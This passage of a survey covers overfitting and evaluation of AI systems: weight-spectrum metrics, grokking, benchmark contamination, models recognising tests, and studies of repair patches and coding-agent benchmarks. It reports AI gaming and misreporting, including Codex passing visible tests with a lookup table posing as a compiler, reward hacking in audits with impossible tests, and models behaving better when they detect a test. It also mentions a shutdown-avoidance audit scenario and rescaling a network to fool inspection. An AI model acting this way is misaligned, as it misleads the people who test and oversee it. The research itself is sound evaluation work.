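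Their broadest comparison covers 108 of more than 400 image networks. It includes only architectures with at least five networks and a correlation in the expected direction, so it cannot show how often the correlation runs the opposite way. All these results also concern test accuracy rather than the gap between training and test accuracy. A network that scores 60% on both its training and test data performs poorly without being overfitted.

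A more basic objection is that norms and the fitted α can change when the network's answers do not. Many networks use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying all the weights leading into one unit by 10 and dividing all those leading out of it by 10 changes the norms but leaves the answers, and therefore the gap, the same. The fitted α does not change if every weight in a layer grows by the same factor, but it can change if the factor differs from unit to unit. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) rejects such measures because they lack this invariance, while *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) defends the use of weight spectra. The measures could still be useful for networks from an honest source, but somebody who wanted a network to pass the inspection could rescale its units to change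 the measurements without improving the network.

### Watching a general rule form

Researchers can try to work out what a network computes instead of reducing it to one number. The clearest success involves grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does badly on held-out ones for a long time before abruptly improving.

Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), studied small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the modulus as 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in language models. It was trained only on example sums and soon answered all of them correctly, while its accuracy on other sums remained low.

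The researchers found that the finished network adds numbers by turning them into angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For a few frequencies k, it represents a number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113. It then combines the values for a and b using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and gives each possible answer c a score that adds up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

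Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, but the terms at different frequencies do not all peak when c is wrong.

Once the researchers knew which frequencies the finished network used, they examined the network at earlier stages of training. In one test they removed all other frequencies and measured how well the general rule worked alone. In another they removed the frequencies the rule used and measured how well the network performed without it. Both measurements changed steadily during the long period before held-out accuracy jumped.

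*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises the training as memorisation, rule formation and cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers still interfere with the rule during formation. The held-out score rises sharply only during cleanup. Weight decay helps explain why the memorised answers disappear, since storing more examples takes more weight, while the rule takes about the same amount however many examples there are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Varma and colleagues used this account to predict a reverse effect, in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising, and that this effect was later confirmed.

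During the long plateau, the held-out test correctly indicated overfitting, because the network performed badly on sums it had not been trained on. Inspecting the network also revealed that a general rule was forming inside it, which the test score could not show.

This success is hard to repeat on a network whose workings nobody has yet explained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measurements from the mechanism at the end of training and only then apply them to earlier stages. *Clustering and Alignment* also describes two algorithms, nicknamed Clock and Pizza, that transformers learn for the same task, so an inspector who looks for only one could miss the other. Modular addition has just 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a tester can check them all in moments, which is impossible for most tasks people care about.

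### Contamination and the probability of a text

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. If its training data included a benchmark question, it may find the question's exact wording unusually predictable. For a text of T tokens, a tester can calculate the average

(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. A value close to zero means that few words were surprising. One variant averages only the least probable tokens, because even an unseen text contains many easy words, whereas a memorised one should have few surprises anywhere.

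A high average is weak evidence of memorisation on its own, because formulaic questions, famous quotations and standard legal wording are predictable even to a model that has never seen the particular item. A cut-off that catches most memorised questions may therefore also flag simple ones. Comparing the old questions with new ones written in the same way removes much of this problem. But a tester who has new questions can also score the model's answers to them and directly measure the gap in performance between old and new questions.

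Another approach uses the order of the questions. In many benchmarks the order is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to others. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the published order, that order has a 1% chance of having the highest probability. This test controls false positives more strictly than a cut-off on ordinary wording, but it misses a model trained on the questions separately or in a different order.

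None of these tests measures how much a benchmark score has risen. In the GSM1k retest, the probability a model assigned to the old problems only weakly predicted the gap between its scores on the old and new problems.

Reinforcement learning makes such traces harder to interpret. In ordinary language-model training, the model learns to predict each word of a question, so repeated exposure raises the question's probability. In reinforcement learning, the question is usually only an input, and training makes the model more likely to generate highly rewarded answers. A model can therefore be trained on a benchmark question many times without getting better at predicting its wording. Later training can also obscure traces of earlier exposure.

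A possible example is the overfitted model in the GSM1k retest whose reward model may have leaked solutions. A tester could instead look for unusually uniform answers to the old questions, but reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers to new questions more uniform.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Suppose it behaves well with probability g when it takes a situation for a test and with probability u otherwise. It takes a share t of test cases and a share d of ordinary cases for tests. Its rates of good behaviour are then

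in tests: tg + (1 − t)u

in ordinary use: dg + (1 − d)u

and the difference is (t − d)(g − u). If t is 90%, d is 10%, g is 99% and u is 89%, the model behaves well in 98% of tests and 90% of ordinary cases. Held-out cases with the same recognisable features have the same t, so they also give 98%, and the measured gap is zero.

The simplest check is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. Anthropic reported such remarks in the system card (safety testing report) for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, point out that a model may recognise a test and act on that without writing it down.

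A model may recognise a test without saying so, and an inspector can look for signs of this in its activations. The inspector records activations during known tests and ordinary conversations, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use it. The inspector can check this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activations while the model runs. If suppressing the pattern for "this is a test" makes the model behave worse, recognition was probably improving its behaviour. The inspector should also suppress unrelated patterns of the same size, because any large disturbance can change what a model does.

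Safety tests often contain harmful or bizarre requests, so a probe could learn to recognise those requests instead of testing itself. Kissane and colleagues found that models make a similar mistake. When shown pairs of real conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also remarked on being tested in about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests. A remark about testing can therefore be a false alarm, and d in the formula above is greater than zero.

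Making tests more realistic lowers t directly. Petri is an AI agent that audits other models by inventing a situation and playing the user. Kissane and colleagues gave it real instructions, tool descriptions and code to build on. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared each audit with a real session of the programming assistant Claude Code and chose which one was the test. The realism score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose wrongly, so a perfectly realistic audit would score about 50%.

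The main experiment used five programming situations with ten audits each. Each situation included a test that was impossible to pass and instructions that forbade the model to edit the tests, which created a temptation to hack the reward. The genuine material raised the realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the judge could still identify the audit in about two-thirds of comparisons.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not hack significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more often, but with a large margin of error. If hacking rates are near 50%, two sets of 50 audits must differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the audits could have missed a moderate effect. Kissane and colleagues add that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is in ordinary use, and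 these audits were not realistic enough to test that.

In another audit, the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. Genuine material alone left the realism score near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the score to 15%, and adding genuine material to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%. The situation itself revealed that it was a test, and a tester cannot easily replace it because the aim is to learn what the model would do in that situation.

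## Human review of code changes compared with tests

Source code is easier to read than a network's weights, and programmers routinely review one another's changes before accepting them. Research on automatic program repair allows a direct comparison of such review with testing. A repair tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a code change (a patch) that makes all the tests pass. These are visible tests, because the tool uses them to choose among patches. Researchers call a patch overfitted if it passes these tests but is wrong.

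Hard-coding the answer for 1900 in the leap-year function would be such a patch, and early tools often produced patches of about this quality. GenProg, one of the first, deletes and inserts statements, keeps the more promising variants and repeats until one passes the tests. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) cites an analysis of GenProg and two similar tools in which 92% to 98% of the patches were overfitted.

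### A study of 189 patches

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) compared ways of recognising such patches. They collected 189 patches that eight repair tools had produced for faults in 13 real Java projects, then recruited 35 professional developers and had five of them judge each patch. Each developer saw the tool's patch next to the one the project's programmers had written, along with the source files and the failing tests, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were equivalent.

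All five developers gave the same answer for 118 patches. A majority agreed on 187, judging 152 wrong and 35 correct. Le and colleagues then used the majority labels to evaluate two methods that take less work.

One approach relied on labels from the researchers who build repair tools. Three research groups had already labelled the patches, which came from their own tools and from competing ones.

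| Majority of developers | Researchers: wrong | Researchers: correct | Researchers: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (152 patches) | 133 | 10 | 9 |
| Correct (35 patches) | 2 | 33 | 0 |

The labels match for 166 of the 187 patches, or 88.8%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because both sides considered most patches wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by comparing the observed agreement with what one would expect if both sides had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions:

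κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.888 − 0.630) / (1 − 0.630) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, 0.70 counts as substantial.

The researchers approved 10 of the 152 patches that the developers considered wrong (7%) and rejected 2 of the 35 that the developers considered correct (6%). These error rates are nearly the same, so the larger number of wrong approvals is not evidence of leniency towards repair tools. But because most of the patches were wrong, the ten wrong approvals made up nearly a quarter of the 43 patches that the researchers called correct.

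For the other method, Le and colleagues generated new tests automatically with two programs that, like the developers, had access to the correct patch. DiffTGen searches for inputs that reach the code where the tool's version differs from the correctly patched one, and compares the outputs. Randoop makes random sequences of calls to the correctly patched version and records the results, which become the expected results for the tool's version. They ran DiffTGen and Randoop 30 times each per patch.

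DiffTGen exposed 27 of the 152 wrong patches and Randoop exposed 31. Together they exposed 51, about a third. A majority of developers had judged each of these 51 patches wrong. Le and colleagues say that each program found fewer than a fifth of the wrong patches, but Randoop's 31 is slightly more than a fifth. They also say that DiffTGen missed 121 patches, but 152 minus 27 is 125.

The generated tests still caught one faulty patch that the researchers had called correct and three that they had labelled unknown. Le and colleagues therefore recommend running generated tests to remove the clear failures and judging the remaining patches by hand.

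### Why passing and failing are unequal evidence

A test pairs an input with an expected result. If the program must handle that input and the expected result is right, a single failure proves that the program has a fault. A pass shows only that the program is right for that input, and a wrong patch may behave correctly on nearly every input that a generator tries. This explains why the two generators raised no false alarms by the majority label but missed most of the wrong patches. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argues that overfitting is unavoidable in program repair because, without a full specification, tests only partly define correct behavior.

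Passing a thousand generated tests does not establish a confidence limit on the error rate in use, because the tests are not a random sample of real cases. Randoop's calls may be random, but their proportions do not match those in real use.

The developers in this study did well partly because they had the correct patch beside them. Most of the patches were small, so they had to compare two short changes, which is much easier than working out the correct change from a description of the problem. Reviewers of new code normally don't have a correct version to compare it with.

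The study also cannot show how often the developers were wrong, because it treated the majority's answer as correct. Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without mentioning the disagreement. Of the eight who replied, five changed their answer to match the majority, although they had judged the patch against a model answer the first time. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, and another had noticed a small difference that other people might ignore.

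### Generated tests on a larger scale

Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches from 14 repair tools. The tools' creators had labelled 257 of them correct and 381 overfitted. Ye and colleagues tested the patches as follows:

1. They ran two test generators, Randoop and EvoSuite, on the program with the human-written patch. The generators recorded what that program did as the expected behaviour.
2. They ran the new tests three times on the same program and threw away any that failed, since those tests gave inconsistent results.
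3. They ran the remaining 4.48 million tests on the programs with the tools' patches.
4. They classed a patch as overfitted if it failed any test.

The tests caught 274 of the 381 overfitted patches, or 72%. EvoSuite, which generates tests to cover as many branches of the code as possible, caught 248 on its own, while Randoop, which generates them mostly at random, caught 118. The tests could also detect patches that crashed or raised the wrong error, whereas DiffTGen compares only output values. DiffTGen caught 143 of the patches, or 37.5%, about twice its share in the earlier study, so part of the improvement over Le and colleagues' results probably comes from the new collection of patches.

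Tests can catch a fault only if they run the faulty code. Test suites that exposed an overfitted patch covered 84% of the branches in the relevant code on average, compared with 51% for those that did not. In the Closure project, whose code needs complicated inputs, the generated tests caught only 9 of 37 overfitted patches.

The patches labelled correct can be used to check the human readers' judgement. Of the 257, 160 were identical to the human-written patch apart from formatting and comments, and none of these failed a test. The other 97 were written differently, but readers had judged them equivalent. Sixteen of these failed at least one generated test. Ye and colleagues examined the failures and concluded that ten of the patches were wrong, and the original researchers agreed on all ten.

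Two of the ten were attempts to repair the same fault. The correct patch adds a statement inside a conditional block, so it runs only when the condition holds. The tool added the same statement one or two lines too early, where it always runs. The program then ran out of memory on ten of the generated inputs. Ye and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would notice this just by reading the patch.

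The researchers then read the 81 patches that had passed every test and found two more that were wrong. In both, the tool had put a new check before an existing one instead of after it, which matters only if the input is missing. The 4.48 million tests had not revealed these faults because no generated test tried a missing input. Testing and reading therefore each found faults that the other had missed.

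The remaining six of the 16 failures were false alarms. In one, the generator had set a numerical tolerance to about −1,397. A programmer would know that a tolerance cannot be negative, but the generator had no information that ruled this out. In another, the two versions calculated the same logarithm in different ways and differed in the last decimal places. Two patches raised the right error from a different function. In the other two cases, the human-written patch was imperfect, and one of the tools' patches was arguably better because it reported an illegal value that the human version silently ignored.

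Ye and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.3% (6 of 257). But the 160 identical patches could hardly have failed, since the tests came from the same code. Among the 85 patches that were correct but written differently, the rate is 7%. A failing test therefore proves a fault only after someone has checked that the test is valid.

The majority label in the earlier study can also be wrong. Three repair tools had produced the same patch for a fault in a charting library. One tool's creators called the patch correct, another's called it overfitted, and the third's could not decide. Le and colleagues' developers judged it wrong. Ye and colleagues discussed it by email with the two groups of creators who had not called it correct, and both eventually agreed that it was correct. In the 2018 study, DiffTGen had flagged a patch for the same fault, probably this one, so at least one of the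 51 flags may have been a false alarm.

At this scale, generating the tests alone took 246 hours of computing time. In Le and colleagues' study, 35 developers had spent up to an hour each on 189 patches. But later researchers can reuse the generated tests on any new patch for the same faults.

*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that falls between testing and reading. The software runs the existing tests on the faulty program, the correctly patched one and the one with the tool's patch. For each program, it looks for invariants, which are properties that held in every run, such as one variable always being larger than another. It flags the tool's patch if the patch breaks an invariant that the first two programs share, or keeps one that the faulty program has and the correct one lacks.

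In one case, a numerical method was stuck in an endless loop. The correct patch stops the loop once the results have settled. A repair tool instead inserted a command that exits the loop during its first iteration, so the test that used to hang now passed, but the program no longer did its job. During a call, the iteration count rose by varying amounts in the faulty and correct versions but always by one in the overfitted version. Running the existing tests was enough to show this difference, even though the overfitted version passed all of them.

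In a collection of 885 patches, invariants alone identified 51% of the 508 that were overfitted. When Le-Cong and colleagues added a trained model that compares the text of the three versions, the share rose to 79%. About 97% of the patches flagged by the combined method were overfitted, which implies roughly 12 false alarms among the 377 correct patches. The invariants are guesses based on a limited number of runs, and this method also needs the correct patch.

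### Checking patches against a formal specification

A formal specification makes it possible to judge a patch without comparing it with another patch. It states in mathematical terms which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of the result. For example, if a program returns the smallest of four numbers, the result must be one of the four and no larger than any of them. Software can then search systematically for an input for which the program violates the specification, or try to prove that none exists.

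In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues wrote specifications for six beginners' exercises, such as finding the median of three numbers. They applied repair tools to hundreds of faulty student solutions, most of them under 30 lines long. They then used a program called Pex to search for inputs on which the patched solutions broke the specification. Pex works out which conditions lead to each path through the code and solves for an input that satisfies them. The researchers ran the patched programs on every input Pex found to confirm the failures.

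The exercises came with 13 to 18 tests each. Zemín and colleagues repeated the repairs with about 100 and about 1,000 additional tests per exercise. The table shows how many patches passed all the tests supplied to the repair tool, and in how many of those patches Pex found no fault.

| Repair tool | Original tests | About 100 more tests | About 1,000 more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 30 of 127 | 10 of 256 | 11 of 193 |
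| Angelix | 23 of 89 | 33 of 36 | 16 of 20 |
| Nopol | 6 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

With the original tests, only 59 of the 248 patches were correct. For Angelix and Nopol, 100 more tests removed nearly all the wrong patches. Angelix also found ten more correct ones, but with 1,000 more tests it often ran out of time and found fewer.

GenProg produced more patches when it had more tests to pass, even though any patch that passes the larger set also passes the smaller one. The extra patches must therefore come from how the tool searched, and Zemín and colleagues attribute them to the randomness of that search. Hardly any of these patches were correct, so even a patch that passes more than 100 tests on a 30-line program can easily be wrong.

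Zemín and colleagues also examined patches that Angelix had produced in an earlier study. They removed duplicates and used the exercises' original tests as held-out tests. Of 2,120 patches, 422 passed these tests, but Pex found faults in 342 (81%) of those that passed. This percentage has limited generality because the 422 patches were for only 61 student programs, and about two-thirds were for a single exercise. Still, the result shows that about 15 held-out tests can be far too few even for a program that finds the smallest of four numbers.

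The share of overfitted patches varies greatly between studies. *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods* (Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues) reports that about 59% of patches from seven repair tools were correct when checked with an automatic verifier, compared with 24% in the table's first column. The programs had full specifications and exactly one fault each. *Test Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Nilizadeh, 2021) describes a collection of 597 such programs. Different programs, tests and tools could all explain the difference, so neither percentage applies to program repair in general.

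Pex is better at proving a patch wrong than at proving it right, because it explores a limited set of paths and can miss faults. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to write the specification first. Zemín and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are scarce and expensive, and do not recommend the method for ordinary industrial use.

### Patches written by language models

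Language models have replaced most older repair methods and work on much larger programs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines patches that three tools based on language models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counted 7.8% of all the patches as correct although they failed the project developers' own test suite, so better use of existing tests would have caught them.

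The researchers also generated new tests to find differences in behaviour between a tool's patch and the human-written one. They found differences in 29.6% of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. In 46.8% of these cases, the two patches took similar approaches but differed in detail. In 27.3%, the tool's patch changed more of the program's behaviour than the human one did.

Two correct patches can behave differently if the problem description leaves details open. The 29.6% of passing patches that behaved differently therefore deserve a closer look, but the share that are wrong may be considerably smaller.

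### Maintainers' judgements of AI pull requests

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) by AI agents. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and their pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR asked the maintainers to review each pull request as they would an ordinary contribution, not to compare it with a known answer.

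The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted patches that had failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

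On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted maintainer scores (standard error 2.7 points). Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Based on these two gaps, about 58% of the patches passed the tests, and maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The gap includes more than overfitting. The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example wordy or contrary to the project's conventions. Clumsy code can give the right answer for every input, so a rejection for style is not evidence of overfitting. A rejection for either of the other reasons means that the tests missed a fault, if the maintainer was right. But the agent had not seen the benchmark's tests, so the fault may be a mistake that the tests did not cover. The fault is evidence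 of overfitting only if someone had used scores on those tests to build or choose the agent.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and were rejected only for style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. By the maintainers' standards, GPT-5 wrote poorer code than the Anthropic models.

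If developers had been tuning their models to the benchmark, the gap between test scores and maintainer scores should have widened over time. METR found that maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore provides little evidence either way about whether developers were tuning to the benchmark.

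The maintainers' disagreement with earlier decisions also makes the size of the gap uncertain. The 68% acceptance rate is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's standard error does not include. If the true rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with sound patches from people and from AI agents. They might have recognised some of the human patches, or guessed from the style that an AI had written others.

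Some of the maintainers' strictness was about details. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR repeated the comparison, counting a patch as good enough if it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. Test scores were still 23.8 points higher without any adjustment for strictness, so strictness about final details cannot explain the whole gap.

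The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest could come from the project, its patches or a strict reviewer. Le and colleagues reduced this problem by having five developers judge each patch.

The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run a project's tests and enforce its style rules before anyone reads a pull request. METR could not run these checks on the old versions of the projects that the patches were written for, and it told the maintainers only that the patches had passed an automated grader based on tests. A maintainer might therefore reject a sound patch out of caution or miss a fault that the checks would have caught. In ordinary work the checks would also flag many style errors, which the author would correct before resubmitting. The agents had only one attempt,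 and METR does not claim that they could not produce acceptable patches with feedback.

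## Experiments that hide some tests from coding agents

The agents in METR's study never saw the tests used to grade their patches. In everyday work, a coding agent usually has tests that it runs after each change, revising the program until they pass. To measure how much such programs overfit, researchers give an agent a written specification and some visible tests and let it work until it finishes or its budget runs out. They then run held-out tests on the resulting program.

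Where the held-out tests come from affects whether a gap between scores on visible and held-out tests indicates overfitting. Gabor and colleagues held back part of an existing collection, so a program fitted to neither part should do about equally well on both. If researchers instead write harder tests to hold out, a program can score lower on them without having overfitted.

### SpecBench's tasks and results

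Zhao and colleagues wrote harder held-out tests for SpecBench, a benchmark they released in May 2026. It has 30 tasks (their list has 31), ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. A reference program passes every visible and held-out test, so all the tests can be passed, though they may not be equally hard.

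The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several models. Each agent worked inside a search program that repeatedly prompted it for a new version. One search method, Linear, always revises the latest version. Autoresearch also follows a single line of revisions but keeps the best version so far. AIDE explores several branches and builds on the version with the highest visible score.

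Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% for nearly every combination of agent and search method, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores with all three methods. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, tended to have smaller gaps, but every model had one. Longer searches did not reliably reduce the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

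The gap also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, which comes to about 50 points from the shortest task to the longest. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 28 points and doesn't mention that it applies to the 90th percentile. The R² of the fit is 0.21, so program length accounts for about a fifth of the variation and is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

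The largest gap between visible and held-out scores that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail came from a lookup table presented as a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in the table. The supposed compiler computed a fingerprint of each input program, found the matching entry and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Because AIDE ranks versions by their visible scores, it discarded the real compiler in favor of the lookup table.

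### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking because the specification already requires the features to work together. A program with a gap does fall short of the specification, but the agent may have been unable to write a better program.

A simple calculation shows how a lack of ability alone can produce a gap. Suppose that nobody has fitted a program to any test, and that it has the same independent chance of handling each feature correctly. A combined test passes only if every feature in it works.

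| Chance of handling one feature | Single-feature tests | Tests of three features | Tests of five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

The weaker program has the larger gap, and the gap grows as the tests combine more features. The larger gaps that SpecBench found for weaker models and for longer tasks could therefore arise without gaming. But the calculation cannot explain a gap of 45 points when the visible score is close to 100%. Such a gap requires either that combining features is hard in itself or that the agent fitted its program to the visible tests.

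Near-perfect visible scores also limit comparisons between models. If every model passes almost all the visible tests, each model's gap between visible and held-out scores is roughly 100% minus its held-out score. Ranking models by this gap is then almost the same as ranking them by how well they handle the harder, held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits in the programs they inspected. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts did not share the information they needed. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this failure was not deliberate reward hacking. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one changes the score by about 9 percentage points.

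Zhao and colleagues then added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. They suggest that the combinations in those tasks are difficult in themselves, which is the rival explanation to overfitting. Even the database result is ambiguous, because harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score.

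A compiler that nobody had tuned on SpecBench's visible tests provides clearer evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using the GCC torture suite, a different collection of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Fitting to the visible tests cannot explain this 14.5-point gap. Almost all of it came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which make up 61 of the 299 held-out tests. The torture suite checks only valid programs, so the compiler's developers had missed this requirement. About half of the held-out tests (150) were not new to this compiler because they came from the torture suite.

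A second held-out set of single-feature tests, written in the same way as the visible ones, would separate the two explanations. Let V be the visible score, F the score on these new single-feature tests and C the score on the combined tests. Then

V − C = (V − F) + (F − C)

The difference V − F estimates overfitting to the visible tests, and F − C measures the extra difficulty of combining features. The database has V = 100% and C = 35%, a gap of 65 points. If F were 97%, the estimated overfitting would be only 3 of those points, compared with 50 if F were 50%. The lookup table would fail nearly all the new single-feature tests, so almost all of its gap would be due to overfitting.

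Another control is to have the same agent write the program from the specification alone, then score it on both the visible and held-out tests. If the gap between the two scores is nearly as large as it was for the program written with access to the visible tests, the held-out tests are harder for that agent.

### Gaps when the held-out cases are similar

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and held-out scores on 21 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or reconstructing a machine part from drawings. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. The average gap between the two scores was 18 points, on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of what is attainable.

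The gap averaged 10.6 points on the nine tasks whose visible and held-out cases came from the same source, and 23.8 points on the tasks whose cases differed by design. Two of the tasks in the second group required models to work on new machines or in new regions, and had gaps of 67 to 70 points. Without them, the second average falls to 9.0. Cole and colleagues say that gaps on such tasks are expected and are not overfitting, a more cautious interpretation than Zhao and colleagues give their own results.

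The average gap of 10.6 points comes mostly from four of the nine tasks. The gap was at most 3.1 points on the other five, so those four must average about 20. Software tasks give credit for speed only after the program passes correctness checks, so a rare fault can cause a large drop in score. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the held-out cases.

Deliberate cheating explains very little of the average gap. Cole and colleagues counted attempts to raise the score without doing the intended work in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%, after language models read every transcript and people checked the models' findings. Agents can also overfit through ordinary work. On a task to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs all programs.

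Comparing models on the same tasks provides another control, because every model faces the same increase in difficulty. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, about twice the median for the other models. On two tasks that involve reconstructing objects from drawings or scans, it ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts. The added difficulty alone would not explain those drops in rank.

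In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build or extend other AI agents, with two visible test cases per task. Among the agents built from scratch that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, the average score on the held-out cases was 9.9. The held-out cases also cover stated requirements that the visible ones leave out, so the gap combines overfitting with failure to carry out the specification.

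Telling an agent about the held-out tests does not eliminate overfitting. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude and Codex improved an algorithm on Quran recitation data. The experimenters told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorising the visible rows would not help. The table gives error scores, so lower is better.

| Run | Visible error | Held-out error | Versions tried |
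|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, run 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 12 |
| Claude, run 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 7 |
| Claude, run 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 8 |
| Codex, run 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 20 |
| Codex, run 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 8 |

The Codex run with by far the lowest visible error did slightly worse on the held-out set than the best Claude run. In the other Codex run, errors in declining to answer, which are one component of the score, made up 0.5 of the 0.588, so the large gap reflects one specific failure. Five runs on one task are too few to compare the two agents in general.

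A program that was never revised can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. According to *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed all visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones. In one experiment, a model passed the visible tests on its first attempt in all 55 cases. Five of those programs still failed the hidden tests, and more rounds of revision could not have helped because no visible test exposed the faults.

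### Patches fitted to a model's own tests

Bug reports for real software seldom come with a test for the fix. Some repair systems therefore ask a language model to write a test from the report, then use it to choose or revise a patch. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues studied this practice in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2026), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both with the same model, while the benchmark's own tests stayed hidden.

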